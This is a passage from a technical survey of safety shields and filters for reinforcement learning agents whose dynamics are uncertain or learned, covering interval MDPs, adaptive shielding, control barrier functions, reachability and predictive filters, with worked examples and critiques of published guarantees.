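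More data sometimes made the old policy perform worse under the shield. As the intervals narrowed, more actions met the fixed threshold, and some were riskier than those the shield had allowed before. A threshold that works well with wide intervals can be too lenient with narrow ones, because the uncertainty provides part of the protection.

These results do not measure how often the agents caused harm. Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from reward, since only unsafe states carry a negative reward. Harm must have occurred if the average reward is negative, but it may also have occurred if the average is positive. They also compare shielded agents with unshielded ones, not with agents whose shield uses point estimates. Some of the improvement may come from the graph and the list of unsafe states, which the shield has and the unshielded methods lack.

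### Choosing the permitted actions in advance

A designer can limit total risk without budgets by fixing a list of permitted actions for each state. In *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) compute the longest such list for which every policy that follows it meets the requirement under any probabilities the intervals allow. Their guarantee covers policies that choose one fixed action in each state.

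The problem is harder than checking actions separately, because whether one action is acceptable depends on which others are on the list. Huynh and colleagues turn it into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each state-action pair has a variable that is 1 if the list includes the action and 0 if it doesn't. The program maximizes the sum of these variables while keeping the worst-case risk of the whole list within the limit.

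In a small example, a robot must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.65. It can move fast and reach the goal directly with a probability of about 0.78, or move at medium speed, which is safer per move but takes two moves. The shield allows only the fast action if each transition probability is uncertain by 0.1 in either direction, but allows both if the uncertainty is 0.05. Halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as much data, which here would let the robot also choose medium speed.

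In the four-step example, the list is more restrictive than a budget. The limit is 0.2 and each shortcut has a crash probability of up to 0.113. Two shortcuts could have a total risk of 0.213, so the list can include a shortcut at only one step, which the designer has to choose in advance. If the designer chooses the first step, the list blocks an agent that would take its only shortcut at the third, even though that agent is just as safe. A budget lets the agent take its shortcut at any step.

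The effect of this inflexibility varies. Heck and colleagues compared shields with and without memory under an exact model and found a large difference for their delivery drone. In their power-management task with a limit of 0.2, however, the shield without memory allowed 92.4% of a reward-seeking agent's actions, slightly more than the 90.8% that the shield with memory allowed.

On four benchmarks, the lists by Huynh and colleagues kept between 67% and 99.98% of the actions in states where the agent had a choice. A single safe policy kept between 24% and 50%, but it is a weak baseline because it keeps exactly one action per state by definition. The percentages also count every action equally, so a list can score well by permitting many useless actions and blocking the few that earn reward.

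Computing time depends more on the number of choices than on the number of states. Huynh and colleagues solved an obstacle-navigation model with 113,036 states in about three seconds, but hardly any of those states offered more than one action. A vehicle-navigation model with only 567 states took 43 minutes, because the agent had a choice in nearly every state. Both times are for the faster of their two formulations in each case.

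Huynh and colleagues take the intervals as given. If a designer learns them from data, the guarantee on the list holds with the same confidence as the intervals, as does the guarantee for the shield with budgets. New data could justify a longer list, but the designer would have to solve the optimization problem again to find it.

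## What is lost while the monitor is still learning?

Many agents have no simulator or past records from which to build a shield, so their monitor has to learn from what the agent does in the real environment. Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, call the resulting safety risks unavoidable when nobody knows the environment in advance. The monitor needs an accurate model to keep exploration safe, but the agent has to explore, sometimes unsafely, before the model becomes accurate.

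### What the data cost in accidents

If an action has a true risk of 1% and the limit is 2%, a designer needs about 600 trials to confirm with 95% confidence that the action is within the limit, and those trials cause about six accidents. If the risk and the limit are both 100 times smaller, the designer needs about 60,000 trials, which still cause about six accidents. The number of accidents depends on how many times smaller the risk is than the limit. An action with a true risk of 0.1% and a limit of 1% can pass after 299 trials without harm, and it has a 74% chance of completing them harmlessly.

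The learning method also determines which mistakes last. A shield that uses point estimates tends to keep blocking useful actions if it overestimates their risk, but it corrects underestimates after they cause harm. Suppose the shield blocks any action with an estimated risk above 5%, and each action has been tried five times. An action with a true risk of 2% has a 10% chance of causing at least one accident in those trials. Its estimated risk is then at least 20%, so the shield blocks it, permanently if nobody tries it again. An action with a true risk of 10% has a 59% chance of causing no accident in its trials. The shield then allows it, and the agent keeps using it until enough accidents correct the estimate.

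Learning during operation also weakens the statistical guarantee. Standard confidence intervals assume a number of trials fixed in advance, but here that number depends on earlier results, and the monitor recalculates its intervals many times. A designer can restore the guarantee by dividing the permitted error probability among all the sample sizes at which the monitor might use an interval. If the permitted error probability is 0.00005 per transition, dividing it equally among 10,000 sample sizes makes Hoeffding intervals about 37% wider.

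### Learning the shield and the agent together

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and colleagues let an agent explore, learned a Markov decision process from the recorded runs, computed a shield from it and repeated these steps. A shield that relies only on such records can detect a danger only after it has appeared in a run, so the first violations happen before the shield can prevent them.

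Brorholt and colleagues reduce this cost by assuming that the designer already knows the transition graph, which samples alone cannot establish, and has to learn only the probabilities. Their method runs in a loop:

1. Compute a first shield from prior assumptions, before there are any data.
2. At each step, let the agent take the allowed action it rates highest, with probability 0.95. Otherwise, pick a random action from the full list, including those the shield blocks.
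3. Record the transition and update the agent's estimate of how much reward the action earns.
4. After every 1,000 episodes, estimate the probabilities again and compute a new shield.

The shield follows the worst-case method of Galesloot and colleagues and checks each action separately. By default, it uses a horizon of 100 steps and a risk threshold of 0.05. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the safest action and any others whose risk is within 0.01 of the safest action's risk.

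### Three ways to estimate the probabilities

Brorholt and colleagues compare three estimators. One is a point estimate that starts from a prior guess and moves toward the observed frequencies. Another uses Hoeffding intervals and is the only one of the three with a statistical guarantee for finite data.

The third, which they use by default, is called linearly updating intervals. Suilen, Simão and colleagues developed it for MDPs in 2022. Each transition starts with an interval and a strength, which is the number of imaginary samples the starting interval is worth. After $n$ real samples in which the transition occurred $k$ times, the new interval is

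$$\left[\frac{m\,\underline{p} + k}{m+n},\ \frac{m\,\overline{p} + k}{m+n}\right],$$

where $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$ are the ends of the starting interval and $m$ is the strength. Brorholt and colleagues set $m$ to 10 when the data agree with the starting intervals and to 5 when they conflict, so that the data outweigh a wrong starting interval sooner.

If the starting interval runs from almost 0 to 1, the upper bound is the frequency the designer would get after adding ten imaginary samples in which the transition occurred. This bound is very cautious for accidents that have never happened. After 10,000 steps without a fall, the upper bound on the fall probability is 0.001, almost the same as the Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.0011 calculated earlier for a model with 1,000 transitions.

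For common events, however, the intervals become too narrow. Their width is inversely proportional to the number of samples, but the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of that number. If the robot slides 1,000 times in 10,000 moves, the interval runs from 0.0999 to 0.1009. If the true slide probability is 0.1, the upper end of an interval computed from 10,000 moves would be too low in about 38% of data sets. It would rarely be too low by more than 0.005, but a monitor that uses it as a reliable upper bound does so without a guarantee.

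With either kind of interval, the designer can use the worst case or the best case. The worst case gives a pessimistic shield, which classifies nearly every action as unsafe before the first update and therefore relies on the fallback rule. An optimistic shield uses the best case and classifies nearly every action as safe until experience contradicts this.

### Comparing the learned shield with an oracle

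To measure the effect of the missing probabilities, Brorholt and colleagues compared their agents with one whose shield had the true MDP, which they call the oracle. They used five simulated environments and 21 configurations, and repeated each run 100 times. The results below are averages for the final policies under the default settings, with a pessimistic shield based on linearly updating intervals.

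| Environment | States | Danger | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Another plane changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | The agent slips toward a predator | 5.27 | 4.4% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | The agent slips into a hole | 57.05 | 3.7% |
| Crossroads | 202 | The more rewarding of two roads is dangerous | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | A gravity well pulls the agent in | 8.27 | 4.0% |

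The loss is clearest in the gravity environment, where the agent earns reward by visiting checkpoints near the well, and later checkpoints are riskier. With the oracle shield, the agent earned 19.86 and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. The learned shield was about as safe, but the agent earned only 42% as much as with the oracle shield. Without a shield, the agent earned 30.35 and 99.2% of episodes were unsafe, even though it was penalized for every violation. On the crossroads, the unshielded agent took the dangerous road, which earned 9.57 and led to harm in 40.1% of episodes.

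In most of the environments, agents with the learned shield also had about as many violations during training as those with the oracle. That result is encouraging, but it does not rule out extra risk from learning. One action in twenty was random and ignored the shield, so some of the violations did not depend on how good the shield was.

The other estimators made different trade-offs. In the gravity environment, the pessimistic shield based on Hoeffding intervals had no unsafe episodes, but the agent's reward was −2.56. These intervals need more data than the others and sometimes never became narrow enough for the shield to approve many actions. In the antlion environment, the same shield did better than the default on both reward and safety, with a reward of 6.33 and 2.8% unsafe episodes. The point estimate did badly there, and in the run that Brorholt and colleagues mapped, the agent hardly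 left the area around its starting point.

Each shield update also disrupts the agent. In the antlion, sinkholes and gravity environments, reward dropped after an update because the agent had learned its behavior under a different list of permitted actions. Reward recovered as the agent adapted.

The model's average error fell most at the first update and changed little afterwards, but the estimates along the agent's usual routes kept improving. The average barely reflects this improvement because it covers every state and action, including many that the agent rarely tries.

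### When a pessimistic shield is less safe

In the aircraft environment, the default shield ended with 8.3% of episodes unsafe, while one of the less pessimistic versions ended with 5.2%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and uses it often. The intervals along that route become narrow, so it looks safer than routes the agent has hardly tried, and the shield then keeps the agent on it.

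An example with two routes shows how this happens. The agent has taken route A 1,000 times, with 80 accidents, and route B five times, with none. The true risks are 8% for A and 2% for B. With linearly updating intervals, the worst-case risk is 8.9% for A and 67% for B. Neither meets a 5% threshold, so the shield falls back to allowing only A, the route with the lower worst-case risk.

An optimistic shield would compare a risk of 7.9% for A with almost zero for B and send the agent along B. Optimism is safer in this example only because B, the untested route, happens to be good. If B had a true risk of 30%, the agent would probably have two or three accidents there before the shield switched to A.

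Under the pessimistic shield, route B needs well over 100 trials before its worst-case risk is close to A's. An agent that explores only permitted actions will never try B, so Brorholt and colleagues let random exploration ignore the shield. If the agent chooses randomly between the two routes 5% of the time, it takes B in one episode out of 40, and it will take more than 4,000 episodes before the shield starts allowing B.

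They also tested restricting exploration to permitted actions. In some environments, this made no significant difference to reward because the first route the agent found was already good. In the antlion and gravity environments, it kept the agent from discovering better routes.

The shield's risk threshold does not limit the risk an agent takes when it ignores the shield. An agent with a 5% chance of acting randomly at each step takes at least one random action in 64% of 20-step episodes and in 99.4% of 100-step episodes. Any of these actions could be one that the shield has correctly identified as dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues suggest directing the random choices toward states and actions with little data, which would at least avoid repeating known mistakes. They also suggest starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter over time.

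### How the horizon and the update schedule change the losses

A longer horizon made the learned shield in the gravity environment safer, but the agent earned much less.

| Horizon | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a horizon of 50 steps, the agent with the learned shield earned almost as much reward as the agent with the oracle, but 13.2% of its episodes were unsafe, roughly three times the oracle agent's 4.5%. At equal safety, not knowing the probabilities reduces the reward by more than half. Part of the decline in reward down the table would also occur with an exact model, since a longer horizon takes more future danger into account. But with a pessimistic shield, every additional step also adds another worst-case assumption.

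On the crossroads, a shield with a horizon of up to 75 steps let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, the shield kept the agent on the safe road, and no episodes were unsafe. The dangerous road carries a risk at each of its 100 steps, so a shorter horizon counts only part of the total risk at the junction, as on the flooded valley road.

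The other environments were less sensitive to the horizon. Aircraft episodes last only 20 steps, so extending the horizon from 25 to 200 changed nothing. In the antlion environment, the unsafe rate was 3.1% at horizons of both 6 and 200 steps and somewhat higher in between.

Updating the shield more often doesn't always make the agent safer. In the aircraft environment, 12.9% of episodes were unsafe with updates every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0% with updates every 2,000. In the antlion environment, more frequent updates raised harm from 4.0% to 9.7% and lowered reward from 6.06 to −10.74, probably because an early update based on little data can commit the agent to a poor route. However, the sinkholes agent earned more with frequent updates, and in the gravity environment they removed all the harm and nearly all the useful behavior. A designer would have to find the right schedule by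 testing, which is difficult when every test may cause accidents.

### One method with an exact model, a learned model and no model

*RECREG*, by Goodall and Belardinelli, makes a more direct comparison possible, because the same method can run with an exact model, a learned model or no model. In each case, the agent learns one policy for earning reward and a separate backup policy for avoiding harm. The shield allows an action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a threshold for that step. The thresholds add up to at most the total permitted risk, so a limit of 0.05 over 100 steps might give each step a threshold of 0.0005.

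With an exact model, the guarantee applies from the first episode and for any reward-seeking policy. But the theorem needs correcting because its proof omits risk that even the backup policy cannot avoid. Suppose the limit is 0.1 over ten steps, so each step has a threshold of 0.01. If the first step has an unavoidable risk of 0.09 and the agent then takes nine shortcuts with a risk of just under 0.01 each, the total risk is about 0.17. A safe bound is the backup policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the thresholds, which is at most twice the limit.

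With a learned model, the guarantee holds only after the agent has visited every state-action pair often enough. The required number of visits grows with the number of states and with the square of the horizon divided by the permitted error. For 100 states, four actions, a horizon of 100 steps, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives about 16 billion visits to each pair. Some of those pairs are dangerous, and the theorem does not bound the harm the agent causes while visiting them.

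Without a model, the method learns the risk of each action directly. After every step, it adjusts its estimate for the action just taken, using the outcome and the estimated risk of the state that followed. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that these estimates eventually become correct, but they don't say how many steps it takes before the agent is safe. Their proof also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state forever, which a working shield prevents unless the agent sometimes ignores it. In the proof, the backup policy's estimates of harm start at zero, so it initially rates any untried action as perfectly safe.

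Four tasks have published results for all three versions. The table gives the reward, with the share of episodes that had a violation in brackets. It also includes results for ordinary learning without a shield.

| Task | Permitted violations | No shield | Exact model | Learned model | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 4% | −0.02 (100%) | −21.4 (4.9%) | −22.9 (1.5%) | −21.7 (3.9%) |
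| Bridge crossing | 5% | 0.30 (63.2%) | 1.00 (0%) | 1.00 (0.2%) | 1.00 (0.2%) |
| Gridworld with bombs | 1% | 32.7 (100%) | 26.3 (0.3%) | 23.2 (0.4%) | 26.5 (2.1%) |
| Small Pac-Man | 1% | 0.99 (60.4%) | 0.995 (0.3%) | 0.063 (1.6%) | 0.912 (10.6%) |

Learning caused almost no loss on the bridge but a large loss in Pac-Man. Of the two Pac-Man versions without an exact model, the one with a learned model stayed close to the permitted level of harm but lost 94% of the reward, while the one with no model kept 92% of the reward but had a violation rate more than ten times the limit. The gridworld shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Goodall and Belardinelli say that the method missed its safety target mainly in tasks with many states, where estimating risk and exploring are harder.

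The table leaves out most of the harm that matters during learning, because it covers only the last 100 episodes of training, averaged over ten runs. A version that caused hundreds of accidents early on and then became safe would look as good as one that was safe from the start. Only the version with an exact model has a safety guarantee for the early episodes.

Even the exact results are a slightly loose baseline. Fixed thresholds for each step are usually too strict, so Goodall and Belardinelli also keep a running budget, but they subtract only the immediate risk of a violation from it, so it can miss delayed risk. On the warehouse floor with no time limit, continuing in lane 2 has a total risk of 0.022 but no immediate risk, because the robot has to slide into lane 1 before it can fall. With a limit of 0.03, the shield would let the robot continue in lane 2, and the budget would not shrink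 until the robot slid. From lane 1, even the safest behavior leads to a fall with probability 0.111, nearly four times the limit.

The budget method by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this because it counts the risk a robot took against its budget even if the robot did not slide. With an exact model, RECREG earned more than that method in all four tasks, for example 26.3 versus 19.0 in the gridworld. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to the extra choices an agent must learn when it also divides a budget. RECREG's looser accounting for delayed risk may also explain some of it.

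## What survives model error in continuous control?

Shields for finite systems rely on counting how often each action leads to each next state. A designer cannot do this for a drone or a car, because its position and speed vary continuously and it almost never returns to exactly the same state. Control engineers instead bound how far the real motion can differ from the model's prediction, and build that bound into the safety filter that checks the agent's proposed inputs, such as steering or thrust commands.

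Three types of filter are common. A control barrier function limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region, but model error may let the system slightly past that edge. A Hamilton-Jacobi reachability filter uses a set, computed in advance, of every state from which the system can stay safe, but it can intervene too late if the model is wrong. A predictive filter keeps a backup plan ready at every step, but model error can leave it without one.

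### A barrier that gives way by a known amount

Suppose a cart moves along a track and its position $x$ must never exceed 1. The agent chooses a speed $u$, and in the model the cart moves at exactly that speed. Let $h = 1 - x$ be the distance to the limit. The filter allows any speed up to $2h$ and reduces faster ones to $2h$. The cart may travel at speed 1 when it is 0.5 from the limit, but only at 0.2 when it is 0.1 away. In the model, the cart has to slow down as it approaches the limit and never passes it.

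The function $h$ is a control barrier function. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, give the general definition. The safe region consists of the states where $h \ge 0$, and every state must have an input that satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. For the cart, $\alpha(h) = 2h$. The filter chooses the input closest to the agent's proposal among those that satisfy the inequality.

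Now suppose the track slopes slightly, so the cart really moves at $dx/dt = u + d$, but the model omits the drift $d$. If the agent always drives as fast as the filter allows, the cart settles at $x = 1 + d/2$, where the permitted speed cancels the drift. With a drift of 0.2, it can go no further than $x = 1.1$, which is 0.1 past the limit, because the filter there requires a reverse speed of 0.2.

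Moving the barrier inward by 0.1, so that $h = 0.9 - x$, restores the guarantee for any drift up to 0.2. This has the same effect as subtracting 0.2 from the permitted speed.

| True drift | Furthest position, barrier at 1 | Furthest position, barrier at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |

The margin makes the filter more conservative, so on a level track the cart can no longer use the last tenth of the permitted distance. The guarantee also depends on drift staying within the bound of 0.2. A drift of 0.3 would take the cart past the limit, though only by 0.05.

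With a drift of 0.2, a steeper rule such as $u \le 10h$ would reduce the overshoot to 0.02 without moving the barrier. But the cart would then have to brake 25 times as hard at the same distance from the limit, and its motor may not be able to. Errors can also reinforce each other. If the motor also delivers only half the commanded speed, the original filter lets the cart pass the limit by 0.2, because it takes twice the command to cancel the drift.

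### Only errors toward the limit matter

Taylor and colleagues generalize this calculation under the name projection-to-state safety. They define $\delta$ as the difference between the real and the predicted rate of change of $h$. Suppose this difference never exceeds $\bar\delta$ in size and the filter uses $\alpha(h) = kh$. A system that starts in the safe region then always stays in the larger region where

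$$h \ge -\bar\delta / k.$$

For the cart, this gives the same 0.1 as before. The result is useful if harm begins only outside the larger region, or if the designer has moved the barrier inward to allow for the difference.

The bound depends only on $\dot h$, so model errors that leave $\dot h$ unchanged do not affect the guarantee. For example, if $h$ is a drone's distance from a wall, the model can be badly wrong about the drone's speed along the wall. Similarly, in the exact version of the simulation lemma for finite systems, moving probability between equally dangerous states adds no error to the predicted risk.

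A designer can therefore learn a correction to $\dot h$ instead of a complete model of the dynamics. As the correction improves, the guaranteed region shrinks toward the intended one. Taylor and colleagues tested this with a Segway. In simulation, the Segway had to stay within one meter of its starting point. On the real machine, the filter kept its tilt and tilt rate within an ellipse around the upright position. In both tests, learning reduced the largest error in $\dot h$, which improved the guaranteed lower bound on $h$.

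However, Taylor and colleagues took the largest error from the same run for which they calculated the bound. The calculation therefore shows what the guarantee would have been if they had known that error beforehand. A designer who wants a guarantee before the run needs an error bound that covers every state the Segway might visit. They leave finding such a bound from data to future work.

### The largest safe set, and the latest possible intervention

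The cart in the example can change its speed instantly, but most machines have inertia. The obvious barrier may then require more braking than the machine can produce, and finding a valid one is difficult. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes one by finding every state from which some control can keep the system safe, even against the worst disturbance within stated bounds. It also finds that control. The calculation works backward from harmful states, much like the marking procedure for a hard shield, but over continuous states.

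In the earlier example of an object approaching a wall, with one unit of braking and a distance of 8, the highest safe speed is 4. If the braking might be as weak as 0.8, the highest safe speed falls to about 3.6.

Such a filter can leave the agent alone until it reaches the edge of the safe set. This is ideal when the model is exact, because the filter never intervenes earlier than necessary, but it leaves no margin for model error. Suppose the filter assumes a braking strength of 1 when the real strength is 0.8, and the object is at distance 8 from a wall, moving toward it at speed 4. The filter brakes fully and immediately, but the object needs a distance of 10 to stop, so it hits the wall at a speed of about 1.8. The cart's filter could correct for an unexpected slope by reversing harder, but this filter is already braking as hard as it can.

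A designer can prevent this by including the possible error in the disturbance bounds, but doing so makes the safe set smaller. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* starts from approximate knowledge of the dynamics and uses Bayesian methods to update the safety analysis as data arrive, making it less conservative where the data support that.

Recomputing the set takes a lot of computing power. A grid with 100 values per dimension has 10,000 points for a system with two state variables, 100 million for four and a trillion for six. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, put the practical limit for computing such safe sets at three or four dimensions. Engineers therefore often compute the set once, before deployment, assuming the model is perfect. Such a set becomes inaccurate when the dynamics are uncertain,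 according to *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (2020). The paper's method starts with a conservative set and updates it during operation as the robot learns about its own dynamics.

Several methods reduce the computation needed for updates. According to *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), earlier work on updating the analysis from new data could handle only about two dimensions. The paper's method speeds up the calculation by splitting the system into smaller parts, starting from the previous solution and adapting the grid. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) starts from an approximate barrier function, which may be unsafe, and uses reachability to repair it.

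Approximating the barrier with a neural network also reduces computation, but it adds an error that can occur even when the dynamics are known exactly. In *State-action control barrier functions*, He, Shi and colleagues (2023) allow for this error by requiring that, at every safe state, some input bring the system inside the boundary by a fixed margin. Small approximation errors then do not make the filter unsafe. Most of their analysis assumes known dynamics, so the margin covers errors in the learned barrier but not, by itself, errors in the model.

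### Keeping a backup plan

A predictive filter avoids computing the whole safe set by checking only the current situation. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a version that works as follows at each step:

1. Search for a sequence of inputs that keeps the predicted states within their limits and ends in a small region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
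2. Among these plans, choose the one whose first input is closest to the agent's proposal, and apply that input.
3. If no full-length plan exists, search for one that is shorter by the number of steps since the last full-length plan.
4. Once the allowed length has reached zero, use the known controller.

The third step always succeeds with an exact model, because the rest of the previous plan is still valid. With a learned model, the system ends up in a slightly different state than predicted, so the rest of that plan may cross a limit.

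The remedy is constraint tightening. The filter plans with stricter limits than the real ones, and the margin grows with each step into the future. If the limits are scaled to 1, the margin after $i$ steps is

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\, \frac{1 - \sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1 - \sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the margin for one step and $\sqrt\rho$ is the factor by which feedback can shrink a deviation in each step. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and feedback halves any deviation at each step. The margins are then 0.02, 0.03, 0.035 and so on, and never exceed 0.04. If feedback could not correct deviations at all, the margin would reach 0.4 after 20 steps.

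Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The filter started with a little data from around the downward position and used plans of 20 steps. With their settings of $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the margin after 20 steps is 0.38, only slightly less than the 0.40 it would be without feedback. With plans of 58 steps, the margin would exceed 1 and leave no room. A longer plan gives the system more time to return to safety but also tightens the planning limits.

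The filter can reduce this problem by accepting only plans that stay where the model is accurate enough, so that it does not have to assume the worst error found anywhere in the state space. In the test, the pendulum reached the upright position after eight practice episodes, or 30 seconds, without breaking a limit. The same learning method broke the limits when it ran without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

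The theorem behind the filter guarantees safety at all future steps, with a stated probability, as long as a plan exists at the start. But it proves only that any margin covers some small enough model error, without giving the size of that error. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest estimating the size by simulating the filter with models drawn from the learned distribution, so the estimate depends on that distribution being realistic. In the pendulum test, they used one standard deviation as the range of model uncertainty. If the errors are normally distributed, the true value lies outside that range about 32% of the time, so the successful run doesn't show that the filter met a high safety probability.

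### When the filter cannot find a plan

An unexpected gust or an underestimated model error can push the system into a state from which no plan meets the limits. The optimization problem then has no solution, so the filter cannot provide a safe input. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2021 paper notes that even minor errors in the design assumptions can cause this.

A simple fix is to let the plan break the limits by as little as possible. This always produces an input, but the system may never return to safety, because at each step the filter could find a new plan with an equally small violation a few steps ahead.

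Wabersich and Zeilinger add two requirements that rule this out. The limits become stricter with each predicted step, so following a plan for one step reduces the amount by which the rest of it violates them. The end of the plan must also satisfy a control barrier function that pulls the system toward the final safe region. Together, these requirements shrink a weighted total of the planned violations to zero, provided the system starts within a certain distance of safety and no further disturbance occurs.

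In one simulation, a car traveling at about 5 meters per second had to stay within 2 meters of the center of its lane. The filter planned 2.5 seconds ahead and brought the car back from every extreme starting state that Wabersich and Zeilinger tried. After the initial deviation, however, the simulated car behaved exactly as the model predicted. The proof of recovery does not cover a model that is always wrong in the same direction, because that error acts like a disturbance that never stops. The method also cannot undo harm that occurs as soon as the system breaks a limit, so it helps most when the designer sets the limit some distance short of the real danger.

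### Error bounds from Gaussian processes

All three filters need a bound on model error, and a Gaussian process is a common way to get one from data. It predicts an unknown function from nearby measurements and gives each prediction a standard deviation that is small near the data and large far from it. A formula called the kernel specifies how similar the function's values should be at neighboring points.

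Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, use a standard bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true value of each component of the dynamics lies within $\beta\sigma$ of the prediction, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation at that point and

$$\beta = B + \sigma_{\text{noise}} \sqrt{2\left(\gamma + 1 + \ln\frac{n}{\delta}\right)}.$$

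Here $n$ is the number of components, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and $\gamma$ measures the most information the given number of measurements could provide about the function. The bound holds simultaneously for all states, inputs and amounts of data, so a filter can keep using it while it learns.

The designer has to supply $B$, an upper limit on the unknown function's complexity, as measured by the kernel. Functions that change sharply need a larger $B$. Suppose there are two components, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 10 and $\delta$ is 0.05. Then $\beta$ is about 2.5 if $B$ is 2, and about 10.5 if $B$ is 10. Where $\sigma$ is 0.05, the cart's barrier would have to move inward by 0.06 in the first case and by 0.26 in the second.

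Finite data cannot confirm $B$, because the function might have a narrow spike between two measurements. The assumption serves the same purpose as the minimum transition probability for finite systems, which rules out possible outcomes too rare to appear in the data. Capone and colleagues consider it mild because the kernel can approximate a wide range of functions. It is harder to justify for a robot that steps from carpet onto ice, because no finite $B$ allows a sudden jump under their smooth kernel. The bound also requires independent, normally distributed measurement noise and treats the kernel as given, although designers usually fit it to the same kind of data.

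A wide error bound can leave a barrier filter with no acceptable input. Suppose the cart can reverse at a speed of up to 0.5, and the bound on its drift is 1. The filter then permits a speed of at most $2h - 1$, which falls below −0.5 when the cart is less than 0.25 from the limit. No available input satisfies the rule there, even if the true drift is zero.

In that situation, Capone and colleagues have the system try the input that would be safest if the uncertainty turned out in its favor, measure the result and update the model. They prove that with high probability the filter finds an acceptable input again before the system leaves the safe region, as long as the system can take enough measurements in time. The method needs no prior model or backup policy, but the designer must supply a valid barrier function and a limit on how fast the state can change.

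In a simulated cruise-control task, the filter had an acceptable input at all times after about 6 seconds of exploration. Reaching that point took about 2 seconds for a simulated quadrotor. Neither system left the safe region. Both simulations allowed a new measurement every 0.00001 seconds, which few real machines could match. When Capone and colleagues lowered the measurement rate, the method sometimes failed, though less often than one that explored with random inputs.

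### A recovery shield with a learned model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes a shield that combines a learned Gaussian process with a backup policy. Before allowing an action, the shield predicts where the system would go if it took the action and then followed the backup policy. It represents the uncertainty at each step with an ellipsoid around the predicted state. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe region and the last one lies inside a smaller region that the backup policy never leaves.

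The designer has to provide the backup policy and the smaller region in advance. The safety theorem also assumes that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are correct and that the uncertainty stays close to a normal distribution as the shield predicts further ahead. Under these assumptions, if each step has a failure probability of at most 0.0001, an episode of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 90%.

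However, the formula for the ellipsoids uses a threshold that is correct only for a single number checked against a limit on one side. With a tolerance of 0.00001, the ellipsoid contains a four-dimensional state with probability 99.89%, not 99.999%. A state outside the ellipsoid may still be safe, so the real risk could be much lower than 0.11%, but proving the stated guarantee requires larger ellipsoids.

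By the end of training, the shield had a measured safety probability of 100% in all ten simulated tasks, averaged over five runs. For five of those tasks, the table compares its return with that of two shields that use the true dynamics, model predictive shielding (MPS) and an extension called DMPS. Both also had no violations. The last column shows constrained policy optimization (CPO), which trains a policy to stay within a safety limit on average and has no shield.

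| Task | Learned model | Known dynamics, MPS | Known dynamics, DMPS | No shield, CPO (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole at a target speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98.0%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (93.9%) |
| Fourth obstacle course | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92.4%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (97.6%) |

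In the pole task, the agent with the learned model earned less than half as much reward as the better of the two agents with known dynamics. In the mountain car and on the obstacle courses, it earned more than both. These differences do not isolate the effect of learning the model, because the methods also differ in other ways and the shields with known dynamics ran without noise. A direct comparison would require running Goodall's shield with the exact dynamics as well.

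The hopping robot scored 1,000 even though the shield overrode the agent at every step, leaving the backup policy in control throughout. The task gives one point for each of the 1,000 steps in which the robot stays upright, so a high score doesn't show that the agent was ever in control. Goodall attributes the shield's complete conservatism to the backup policy and the small region it can guarantee, and a more accurate model would not fix either of them.

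As with RECREG, these results cover only the end of training. Goodall reports temporary violations early in training, before the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates were accurate. The theorem does not apply during that period.

### A guarantee without an end date

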